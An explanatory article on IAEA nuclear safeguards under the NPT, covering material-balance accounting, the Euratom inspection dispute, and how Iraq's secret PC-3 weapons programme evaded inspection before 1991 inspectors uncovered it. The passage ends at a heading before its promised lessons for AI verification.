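# Independent inspection in nuclear safeguards, the Iraq inspections of the 1990s, and their lessons for verifying AI development

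## What are nuclear safeguards, and why are states' own reports not enough?

Nuclear safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, checks that states do not use nuclear material for weapons. The need for them arose from nuclear exports. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of 1953, the United States began supplying other countries with research reactors and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20% of the isotope U-235. Weapons normally use far higher enrichment, but a country that starts with HEU has much less enrichment left to do. The Soviet Union and France soon began supplying reactors too. In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), George Bunn, an American arms control negotiator of the 1960s, describes how the United States first secured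 the right to send its own inspectors to the reactors it had supplied, and how the IAEA then took shape as an international body to do the same job.

Most safeguards today are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known to specialists as INFCIRC/153. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan instead have agreements that cover only particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states accept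 safeguards voluntarily at selected facilities.

Under INFCIRC/153, negotiated in 1970 and 1971, the state measures its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and reports the results to the Agency. Those reports, together with what the state tells the Agency about its sites and activities, make up its declaration. Safeguards start with this declaration, but paragraph 7 also requires the Agency to verify the findings of the state's accounting system. This verification "shall include, inter alia, independent measurements and observations conducted by the Agency".

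### What a report is worth without a check

A state that has secretly taken plutonium out of a peaceful programme has every reason to file the same report as a state that has taken none, declaring that all its material is present and in peaceful use. Someone who reads both reports cannot tell from them which state is cheating.

A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Let *p* be the probability, before any report arrives, that a given state is cheating, and let *d* be the probability that inspectors would expose a false report. Assume that inspectors never accuse an honest state. After a clean report and a clean inspection, the probability that the state is cheating is

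p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Any reassurance the report gives comes from the inspection behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%. With no inspection, *d* is zero and the answer is still 10%, so the report has changed nothing. With a 50% chance of detection, the answer falls to about 5%, and with a 90% chance, to about 1%.

The same *d* also affects the decision to cheat. If a government expects a gain *G* from an undetected violation and a loss *L* from exposure, cheating is worthwhile when (1 − d)G is larger than dL. Nobody can put real numbers on *G* and *L* for a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards terms describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though it says deterrence should be stronger where detection is better. Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 follows the same logic, giving the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion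 of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". It also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb.

Honest states also benefit from independent inspection. Without it, they cannot show that they are honest, and their neighbours may arm out of suspicion.

### The 1946 case that inspection would fail as well

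That worry about suspicion is older than the IAEA. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of 1946 examined, for the US government, how to bring atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal led the board of consultants who did the work. The board started with the same idea as most people, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, and unanimously concluded that it offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare".

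It started from the technical point that building a power reactor and building a bomb require many of the same steps. If nations may take those steps and merely promise not to go on to build a bomb, the only assurance is their promise, and fear that a rival will break its promise is a strong motive to start a secret programme. Inspectors would therefore be working against pressures that the system had left in place.

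The board also raised more ordinary, practical objections, which have held up fairly well. It cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant (a type of uranium enrichment plant) would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments. Good scientists would not want the work, which amounted to auditing and looking for bad faith. Foreigners asking questions in mines and factories would cause friction, and firms would fear for their industrial secrets. Worst of all, an agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology, and its inspectors would not know to look for devices based on principles they had never heard of.

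The board proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations. An international authority would own and run the uranium mines and the plants that produce bomb material, and would conduct research on explosives. Nations could still do less dangerous work under licence, such as most research and running certain power reactors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that if nations were barred from mining uranium, the discovery of a national mine would itself be a "red light". Inspectors would not have to wait for evidence of intent, whereas if nations could mine for peaceful ends, inspectors would still have to work out what the ore was for.

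In the report, the board called inspection a vital component of any system and wanted the other measures so that inspectors would have a smaller, simpler job. It objected to relying on inspection alone to control activities that states remained free to pursue. People sometimes overstate this objection by citing the report as a verdict against inspection itself.

No such authority was ever created. Instead, Article IV of the NPT affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, which West Germany's foreign minister Willy Brandt and other West Europeans took to include enriching uranium and separating plutonium. According to Bunn, West Germany would not have joined a treaty that denied it those technologies. States kept the dangerous plants, which made inspection harder.

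### Could Euratom inspect its own members?

Governments that had accepted inspection still had to agree on who would inspect them. Six West European countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) already had a nuclear agency, Euratom, with its own inspectors. Sterling Cole, an American and the first head of the IAEA, had fought the US government's decision to let Euratom inspect its own members. He thought the decision undermined the IAEA's core mission and would lead other regions to ask for the same arrangement, starting with a "Latinatom".

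The dispute resurfaced in the NPT negotiations and delayed the safeguards article for years. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. In April 1967, Hughes (1967) reported to the State Department's leadership in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* that Moscow was insisting on an article that mentioned only the IAEA. Moscow was not even-handed, since it refused inspection of its own civilian plants. But the objection to self-inspection still applied, because Euratom was an association of the states it inspected.

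West Germany and Italy had several reasons to resist. IAEA inspectors might be Soviet nationals, and according to Bunn, both governments had doubts about permanently giving up the option of nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states also feared, according to an IAEA account of the period, that inspection could be used for industrial espionage and that they would be at a commercial disadvantage to nuclear powers whose own plants were not inspected. Euratom's non-nuclear members, backed by the European Commission, demanded that Euratom's safeguards be treated as equal to the IAEA's.

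The United States was caught between its allies and the IAEA, which it had led the way in creating. Its 1965 draft treaty referred loosely to IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", and its 1966 draft left the safeguards article out. An official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested a way through, in which Euratom's inspectors would act like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside certified accountants, who would periodically check that the bookkeepers' system was sound. The Germans and Italians were not persuaded at first. A State Department history shows that as late as August 1967, American negotiators were still telling the Soviets that the treaty must let Euratom safeguards continue.

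In informal talks in Geneva, the Soviet delegate Roland Timerbaev proposed that states could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording let Euratom's members sign as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. Neither delegation had authority to agree to it, so the Americans cabled it home as a Soviet draft and the Soviets as an American one. This may explain why, in October 1967, the American ambassador Schaetzel wrote of accepting a "Soviet" draft because it would let the Euratom countries negotiate with the IAEA collectively (*Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*, 1967).

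The two powers presented an agreed text on 18 January 1968. Euratom's members apart from France signed the treaty in 1968 and 1969 but delayed ratification until they had seen the inspection rules. The delay gave them a good deal of leverage over INFCIRC/153, the document that set those rules, and some of its clauses look like concessions to them. The Agency must make full use of the state's own accounting system, avoid needless duplication, protect commercial secrets and, if the state asks, draw a special boundary around a commercially sensitive process step. Self-inspection remained the first layer of safeguards but did not replace outside inspection.

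### One inspection cycle, step by step

The cycle begins with the state's declaration. The state sends the Agency an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information for each facility, including its purpose, its layout, where material flows and where staff measure it. The Agency uses this information to divide the state's programme into material balance areas, which are zones small enough for inspectors to establish what enters, what leaves and what is there. The state then reports inventory changes for each month in which they occur, and a full balance after each physical stocktaking.

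Inspectors next audit the records. They compare the state's reports with the facility's ledgers, and the ledgers with supporting papers such as shipping documents and laboratory results. They also check the accounts against the operating records. A reactor's power output, for instance, indicates how much plutonium should have formed in its fuel, so an operator who understates the plutonium also has to falsify the power history. The Agency separately matches one site's recorded shipments with another's recorded receipts. The audit gives the inspector a "book inventory", the amount of nuclear material that should be in the area.

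Inspectors then check what is actually there, usually by sampling. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and use detectors that identify uranium and plutonium from gamma rays and neutrons. In a storage pool, they can look for the blue glow that spent fuel gives off in water, which helps them tell real assemblies from dummies. They send some samples to the Agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also test the operator's instruments, because a scale that is always off in the same direction could hide a loss for years.

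Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so they leave seals and cameras behind. These preserve what the Agency calls continuity of knowledge. If a seal is intact, inspectors do not have to fully remeasure the material they measured last time. If it is broken, they no longer know the contents and must measure again, though the break does not prove theft.

At the end of the cycle, the Agency states its conclusion: how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over the period, and the limits of accuracy of that figure. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the Board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

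INFCIRC/153 tightly limits inspections. A state may reject individual inspectors. Routine inspections cover only agreed "strategic points" and the records. The Agency usually gives between 24 hours' and a week's notice, although it may make some routine inspections unannounced. A reactor gets at most a sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 inspector-days.

### The material balance

At the centre of the cycle is a subtraction. The Agency calls the result material unaccounted for, or MUF:

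MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory measured at the end. The expression in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present.

In an invented example, a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 60 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 390 kg. According to its books, 70 kg should remain, but the stocktaking finds 69 kg.

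MUF = (60 + 400 − 390) − 69 = 1 kg

The accounts of plants that handle powders and liquids never balance exactly. The IAEA's glossary gives 0.5% as the expected measurement uncertainty (one standard deviation) for plutonium fuel fabrication. Applying that figure roughly to the 400 kg that came in gives 2 kg, so a gap of 1 kg is unremarkable. If the stocktaking had found only 61 kg, the gap would be 9 kg, more than four standard deviations, and the operator would have to explain it. MUF should be zero where material comes as countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies.

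To judge how large a gap matters, the Agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal weapon components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other unirradiated compounds; 1–3 months in spent fuel |
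| HEU | 25 kg of contained U-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of contained U-235 | 3–12 months |

The HEU figure counts only the U-235, so it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment or 125 kg at 20%. Conversion times determine how often inspections are needed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that detection time should roughly match conversion time, since detection is of little use once the bomb exists. The Agency's traditional timeliness goals were one month for unirradiated HEU and plutonium, and three months for the same materials in spent fuel.

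These thresholds partly reflect the IAEA's limited budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a weapon. He notes that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that member states already keep tight.

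Measurement error is also a bigger problem at large plants. For plutonium reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the glossary's expected uncertainty is 1%. A plant that separated 800 kg a year would then have a standard deviation of 8 kg on its annual balance, which is one significant quantity. An operator could hide gradual thefts within the measurement error, which the Agency calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). More frequent balances help, as do the seals and cameras.

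### Correctness and completeness

If the fuel plant's balance closes perfectly, the inspectors have confirmed, within their margin of error, that the state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true. A correct declaration can still be incomplete if it leaves out something the state should have declared.

Suppose the state in the example also had a hidden reactor and a hidden reprocessing plant, which together had produced 20 kg of plutonium. MUF would still be 1 kg. None of that plutonium ever entered the fuel plant, so it would not change the four terms of the equation, which are the plant's opening inventory, receipts, shipments and closing inventory. Better scales would not help, because the equation covers only the areas that the state has declared to the Agency.

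Cross-checks can catch some omissions. A mismatch between shipments and receipts, or between a reactor's power history and its plutonium account, may point to undeclared production at a declared site. But a programme that starts with a state's own ore and runs entirely through secret plants can stay out of the declared accounts entirely, and INFCIRC/153 exempts mining and ore processing from safeguards. In the earlier arithmetic, *d* therefore depended on the violation, and could be high for theft from a declared store but close to zero for a plant that no inspector had heard of.

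INFCIRC/153 applies to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and its drafters rejected a proposal to limit inspection to what a state reported. It also provides for special inspections at other locations when the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate, but the IAEA must first consult the state, and disputes go to its Board. In practice, the IAEA spent two decades checking declared material at declared sites, one facility at a time. Iraq built its weapons programme outside the reach of these checks. The IAEA set out to verify that states' reports were complete as well as correct only after that programme was discovered, and this effort led to the Additional Protocol of 1997.

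## How did Iraq run a secret bomb programme while under inspection?

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared nuclear material at a single site, the Tuwaitha research centre south of Baghdad, which IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. Thorne, a former senior official in the Agency's safeguards department, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the inspectors knew of four main facilities there: a Soviet-supplied research reactor called IRT-5000, a small French one called Tamuz-2, a fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. Thorne estimates that these made up not much more than a quarter of the site. A speaker in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American government laboratory PNNL, remembers Tuwaitha as "a huge place with hundreds of buildings".

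The reactor fuel mattered most in those facilities because it contained HEU. By 1990, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq held almost 14 kg of fresh Soviet HEU, 11.9 kg of French HEU that had spent only a little time in a reactor, and almost half a kilogram of fresh French HEU. Even if all of it had been enriched to 93%, this stock would have contained slightly less than 25 kg of U-235, the Agency's significant quantity. That threshold affected how often inspectors came. In 1981 Gruemm, then head of IAEA safeguards, explained in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that the Agency planned two or three visits a year while Iraq had only its first delivery of French fuel, about 12 kg of HEU. It envisaged a visit every fortnight once Iraq had more than a significant quantity of fresh or nearly fresh HEU. The same reasoning probably explains why inspectors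 came twice a year in later years.

The accounts balanced, and the IAEA praised Iraq's compliance. Hymans (2014), reviewing a history of the inspections by the Austrian journalist Gudrun Harrer, writes that just before the 1991 Gulf War the Agency assured the world of Iraq's "exemplary" respect for safeguards. Milhollin (1993), a critic of the Agency, quoted the same word in his testimony to the US Congress, *Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Neither names the official who said it. Milhollin concedes that Iraq's cooperation was exemplary at the places the Agency was inspecting.

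### Richter's warning and the Agency's reply

One inspector, an American named Roger Richter, had said publicly ten years earlier that these checks were too weak. Iraq was then about to start up a much larger French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, Tamuz-1, better known as Osirak. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981. Israel claimed Iraq had meant to make material for bombs there, while Iraq pointed out that it had accounted for all its enriched uranium under IAEA controls. Twelve days after the raid, Richter, who had just resigned from the IAEA section covering Iraq, told US senators that this accounting proved little.

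Richter's testimony, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), described a route to the bomb that a material balance would miss. Iraq had about 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that safeguards did not cover because it was at too early a stage of processing. Iraq could convert the yellowcake in Italian-supplied equipment that was not under safeguards, and place the resulting uranium in or around the reactor core, where neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. It could then extract the plutonium in shielded laboratories, also outside safeguards. Richter thought the reactor could make 17 to 24 kg of plutonium a year, or two to three significant quantities.

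Richter argued that inspectors would have had little chance of finding illicit uranium in the reactor. The IAEA, he wrote, "does not look for clandestine operations." Its inspectors would come three times a year, after several weeks' notice, and Iraq could remove the uranium within days. States could also veto individual inspectors, and since 1976 every inspector in Iraq had been Soviet or Hungarian.

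The Agency's leaders rejected all this. Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* quotes Sigvard Eklund, then the IAEA's Director General, as saying that secret activity at the reactor "would be detected with very high probability". Gruemm noted that Richter had never been to Iraq. By Gruemm's figures, the reactor could have made at most one or two significant quantities of plutonium a year, and only with several full loads of French fuel a year and alterations that an inspector could see by looking down into the reactor pool. The Agency intended to install cameras and visit more often once the French had delivered more fuel. The reactor never ran, so nobody knows how well this plan would have worked, but on the narrow question of Osirak, Gruemm's case was stronger than Richter's.

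The hearing record also contains a written reply to Richter that is headed as the IAEA's, although its wording shows that US officials wrote it and then showed it to the Agency. The officials considered the Agency's rights adequate and thought it "not reasonable for IAEA inspectors to roam across a country" in search of unreported material. They also wrote that Iraq could not produce HEU fuel and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. Gruemm made a similar assumption when he argued that Iraq's undeclared laboratories would be useless without plutonium, which only Tamuz-1 could produce. Neither reply covered the possibility that a country would give up on the reactor and enrich uranium at undeclared sites.

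Iraq began exploring enrichment by 1982. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the weapons effort, later told UN inspectors that the Israeli raid had prompted it, according to the Middle East Policy Council. By his account, Iraq planned to accept the world's sympathy, let Israel believe the threat was over, and continue in secret. This account suits Iraq because it makes Israel responsible for the programme.

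### PC-3

The programme's code name was PC-3, short for Petrochemical-3. Much of what is known about it comes from *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* by Dillon and Baute, who successively led the IAEA unit that inspected Iraq's nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

PC-3 had four groups. Group One worked on gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. In 1987 it switched to centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Group Two ran the main effort, electromagnetic isotope separation. Its machines, called calutrons, send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter U-235 follows a tighter curve into its own collector. Group Two also made the uranium feed for the calutrons and worked on chemical methods to enrich it slightly beforehand. Group Three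 handled engineering services, administration and procurement, and Group Four was to turn HEU into weapons. A separate team at Al Qa Qa, Iraq's main conventional explosives factory, developed the explosive lenses that compress the core of an implosion bomb.

Four purpose-built sites supported this work, and Iraq declared none of them before the war.

| Site | Purpose | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
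| Al Jesira, near Mosul | Uranium dioxide, and uranium tetrachloride to feed the calutrons | Production plants established |
| Tarmiya, about 60 km north of Baghdad | First calutron plant | Buildings almost complete, much of the first-stage equipment installed and under test |
| Sharqat, central Iraq | Second calutron plant | Under construction, no separation equipment made |
| Al Atheer | Weapons development and production | Under construction |

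The two calutron plants would together have produced about 20 kg of HEU a year from natural uranium. Dillon and Baute consider that enough for one implosion weapon, although it is less than the IAEA's significant quantity. Feeding the plants uranium enriched to only 4% could have more than tripled their output. According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, Iraq said after the war that the electromagnetic process had yielded only half a kilogram of U-235 at 4% enrichment.

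Dillon and Baute estimate that the whole programme cost more than $3 billion. Other estimates are much higher. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002) gives $10–15 billion and about 20,000 staff, but doesn't show how it reached those figures. Iraq had also collected nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that, according to Thorne, it had never reported to the Agency. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some from Iraq's own phosphate ore, as a by-product of making fertiliser.

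The programme was hardest to hide at Tuwaitha, where Iraq did most of its development work other than on centrifuges. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who later defected, has described how staff led inspectors along fixed paths that kept the secret buildings out of sight, and rehearsed their answers for days beforehand. Iraq also got one of its physicists, Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji, a job as an IAEA inspector, and so learned how the Agency worked. At sites away from Tuwaitha, Iraq had to hide the work from satellites. David Kay, who led some of the first inspections after the war, found that Iraq had built Sharqat and Tarmiya to the same plans but made them look different. At Tarmiya it had hidden the power and water lines, and kept visible security so light that the plant seemed unimportant.

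The centrifuge work was further behind. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Dillon and Baute's rule of thumb is that producing a kilogram of weapons-usable uranium from natural uranium takes 200 SWU. With foreign help, Iraq had built and run a single carbon-fibre centrifuge that delivered about 2 SWU a year.

200 SWU per kg ÷ 2 SWU per machine per year = 100 machines for 1 kg a year

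To match the 20 kg planned from the calutrons, Iraq would have needed about 2,000 of these centrifuges, linked in chains called cascades. It had designed a cascade of 50 but had not yet built a practical one. Fed with natural uranium, those 50 centrifuges would have produced half a kilogram a year, too little for a quick bomb. The design makes sense only if the feed was already highly enriched, and Iraq had highly enriched uranium in the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. By the standard formula, raising uranium from 50% to 93% enrichment takes only about 3 to 5 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of product.

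### The crash programme

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its scientists were ordered to recover that HEU for a bomb. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, gives the code name as Project 601 and cites an IAEA estimate that Iraq could have extracted about 25 kg. Iraq planned to chemically process fresh and irradiated fuel, enrich part of the product further in the 50-machine cascade, and convert the HEU to metal. It did not admit to the plan until 1995.

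Iraq planned its timetable around the inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council, it intended to let the routine inspection of November 1990 go ahead, divert the fuel afterwards, and have the metal ready by April 1991. On a twice-yearly schedule, the next inspection would have fallen around May. War could make the gap between inspections longer. During Iraq's war with Iran, seven months passed between the Agency's first two inspections of the French fuel, and inspectors carried out the second one at night, under a blackout.

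Inspectors arriving in May 1991 would therefore have discovered the missing fuel after Iraq already had its uranium metal, though Iraq might well not have had a bomb yet. An American intelligence estimate at the time said that building one from a supply of HEU would take six months to a year, and predicted many problems.

Coalition bombing wrecked Tuwaitha in January 1991 and ended the attempt. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites an IAEA report that Iraq was ready that month to start recovering HEU from the Soviet fuel, while Hymans writes that the crash programme had hardly got past the design stage. Both accounts can be true, because processing the fuel was only the first step, and all that existed of the cascade was a design and some building work. When IAEA inspectors returned in May 1991, they found that Iraq had not diverted the HEU.

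### Was the design at fault, or the way the Agency used it?

Dillon and Baute blame the failure of safeguards in Iraq on a "fundamental weakness of the system itself", not on how the Agency's staff ran it. Both men worked for the Agency, so their verdict deserves some caution. But it is largely right about PC-3, because the uranium at Tarmiya never entered the accounts, and even a perfect count of the fuel at Tuwaitha would not have revealed it.

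Still, there were reasons to look further. Dillon and Baute themselves write that press reports from the second half of the 1980s should have aroused suspicion. Iraq's purchases were another clue. After the war, inspectors destroyed or disabled more than 500 tonnes of special aluminium alloys and some 80 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong steel, that Iraq had bought for its centrifuges. The speaker in the PNNL series concludes that checking whether a declaration is complete requires watching what the state is trying to buy. Under INFCIRC/153, however, states reported their nuclear material to the Agency and did not have to report steel purchases.

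It is hard to know how much suspicion alone would have achieved. Thorne remembers years of press speculation but no hard information. The speculation gave the Agency grounds to ask questions, but would not have led it to Tarmiya. In 1991 the inspectors' first leads pointed to centrifuges, although Iraq's main effort was in calutrons. Governments with spy satellites had also missed the calutrons, partly because they assumed that nobody would revive a method the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War.

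The failure at Tuwaitha is harder to excuse. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first inspection team after the war, was surprised to find "a whole, new area" that inspectors had never visited, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. Inspectors could have asked about nearby buildings without satellite images. INFCIRC/153 confined routine inspections to agreed points, but it also let the Agency request special inspections, which it had not done in Iraq. In 1981, US officials had called the Agency's rights adequate and, in the same document, dismissed searches for undeclared material as unreasonable. Part of the weakness was therefore in how governments and the Agency chose to interpret the rules.

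Milhollin suggests a motive for reading them narrowly. The IAEA promoted nuclear energy as well as inspecting it, so any violation it found would show that an export it had helped make acceptable was too dangerous to sell. That incentive was real, but his testimony includes no case from before 1991 in which the Agency saw evidence of an Iraqi weapons programme and suppressed it.

Dillon and Baute's defence is weakest for the crash programme. Iraq would have diverted declared fuel from a declared site, which safeguards existed to catch, and the inspection schedule gave it time to do so. The Agency itself had set the 25 kg threshold, and Iraq's stock of fresh and lightly irradiated HEU fell just below it. US officials said in their 1981 reply that Iraq's agreement set the usual ceiling of 50 inspector-days a year for each French-supplied reactor, but that a staff shortage had kept inspections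 below the desirable level. Monthly visits would have required more inspectors but no change to Iraq's agreement.

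## How did inspectors uncover the programme in 1991?

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors rights that no safeguards agreement had given them. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything it had that was usable in a nuclear weapons programme, including components and research facilities. It had to hand all its weapons-usable nuclear material to the IAEA, admit inspectors, and accept the destruction or removal of whatever they found. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Iraq therefore wanted the inspections to end quickly, and could try to achieve this either by disclosing everything or by disclosing little and hoping that the inspectors would believe it.

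Iraq disclosed little, and the UN Security Council imposed stricter terms. *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, of 15 August, demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" and immediate, unrestricted access to sites, equipment and records. Dillon and Baute write that one reason for the new resolution was the discovery that Iraq had experimented with producing and separating plutonium. The resolution also barred Iraq from all nuclear work except using isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. In resolution 715, of 11 October, the Council approved plans for ongoing monitoring and verification, or long-term checks that a dismantled programme has not restarted. It also asked for a system to monitor other countries' sales of relevant goods to Iraq.

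In PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, Jacques Baute explains that inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere at any time without notice, talk to anyone they needed to, demand any document and use any technology they found helpful. He calls these "dream conditions for verification". INFCIRC/153's limits on routine inspections did not apply. Baute doubts that any treaty could secure such rights, because Iraq accepted them only as a condition of a ceasefire.

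Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer, helped lead the inspections from 1992. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), he describes unarmed inspectors driving themselves to sites by roundabout routes while Iraqi cars followed and radioed ahead. He recalls that helicopter crews had to file flight plans in advance, which ruled out surprise, and that Iraqi guards fired into the air at least once.

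### Who was in charge?

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. According to Hymans, the United States had wanted UNSCOM to do everything, with good reason given the IAEA's record in Iraq. Under the compromise, the IAEA was to inspect the sites that Iraq declared, but formally it could inspect others only if UNSCOM designated them.

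Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, set up a unit called the Action Team on 15 April. It began with Maurizio Zifferero (one of Blix's deputies), three senior professionals and two clerical staff. The team reported to Blix and the Security Council. It was outside the Agency's safeguards department but borrowed the department's inspectors, who knew how to measure and account for nuclear material. The team also needed specialists from governments for enrichment and weapons design. UNSCOM provided transport, radios and medics, and insisted on attaching one of its own nuclear experts to every inspection.

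### From denial to the Al Atheer report

Iraq changed its story several times in 1991, usually after inspectors had found something that the previous version could not explain.

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | No weapons-usable nuclear material | HEU reactor fuel, which the IAEA already knew about and located in May |
| 27 April | Tuwaitha and the HEU fuel, but none of the four purpose-built weapons sites | An oversized power supply at Tarmiya in May; in June, after guards refused entry to an army barracks, a convoy of calutron parts |
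| 7 July | Uranium enrichment, nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium and a little plutonium, all supposedly peaceful | Weapons documents in two Baghdad buildings in September, including a progress report on Al Atheer |
| 14 and 21 October | Weapons research, and Al Atheer's part in it | Further evidence at Al Atheer, late in the year, of a large weapons development effort |

The IAEA could reject Iraq's first declaration without leaving Vienna, because its own safeguards records listed the HEU. Thorne writes that Iraq admitted in its second declaration to some material and facilities that were new to the Agency, while Dillon and Baute describe that declaration as a fairly accurate list of what was already known.

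The first inspectors reached Iraq in mid-May and found the HEU without much trouble. Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where it was. They were less open about the rest of Tuwaitha. Someone had stripped the ruined buildings of equipment, burned records, and apparently wrecked some buildings further after the air raids, scattering debris from elsewhere to hide the evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed rows of identical electrical cabinets and a power supply far larger than such a factory would need.

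Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. The discs turned out to be calutron magnets. Information also surfaced about an Iraqi calutron programme, and veterans of the American wartime calutron project studied photographs inspectors had taken inside Tarmiya.

The second inspection, which began on 22 June, became a chase after these magnets. Guards refused to let the team into an army barracks where overhead images had shown the equipment. After three days of high-level protests, Iraq opened the barracks, but the magnets were gone. Three days later the team arrived without warning at another military camp and was again refused entry. During the argument at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it through village markets and onto a motorway,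 where they photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it only partly covered.

Blix flew to Baghdad, and on 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programme. Dillon and Baute suggest that his visit prompted the declaration. Thorne remembers the visit as bringing no immediate result, and gives more weight to the overwhelming evidence and the threat of tougher sanctions. Iraq still claimed that it had complied with the NPT, but the IAEA's Board did not accept this. The IAEA's *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* records that the Board adopted a resolution on 18 July after considering a report on Iraq's non-compliance.

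For the next two months, inspectors mostly checked the July declaration. They visited plants and looked at unearthed equipment across the desert. Iraq was fairly cooperative and was still lying only about what the enriched uranium was for.

The sixth inspection settled that question in late September, when the team acted on a tip from governments and entered buildings in central Baghdad without notice. In one, Al Niqabat, it found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials took the trunks by force and returned them early the next morning with some papers missing. But inspectors had hidden a few documents in their clothing, including the Al Atheer plant's progress report for the first half of 1990. The report identified Al Atheer as the weapons plant and gave the programme's code name. According to Thorne, it also described calculations for an implosion bomb and work on an initiator,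 the part that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction.

At the second building, PC-3's headquarters, the team refused to hand over any documents. Iraq would not let the inspectors leave with them, so they spent four days in the car park while television crews broadcast the stand-off. The United Nations' chronology *UNSCOM* records that Iraq let them go with the documents after the President of the Security Council issued a statement threatening enforcement. Inspectors had had the right to see every document since August, but Iraq respected it only under that threat.

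Iraq admitted to weapons research in October and then to Al Atheer's purpose, but still said that nobody had decided to build a bomb. An IAEA report from late 1991 calls Iraq's answers to inspectors' questions about the secret progress reports "vague and general".

### What each kind of evidence contributed

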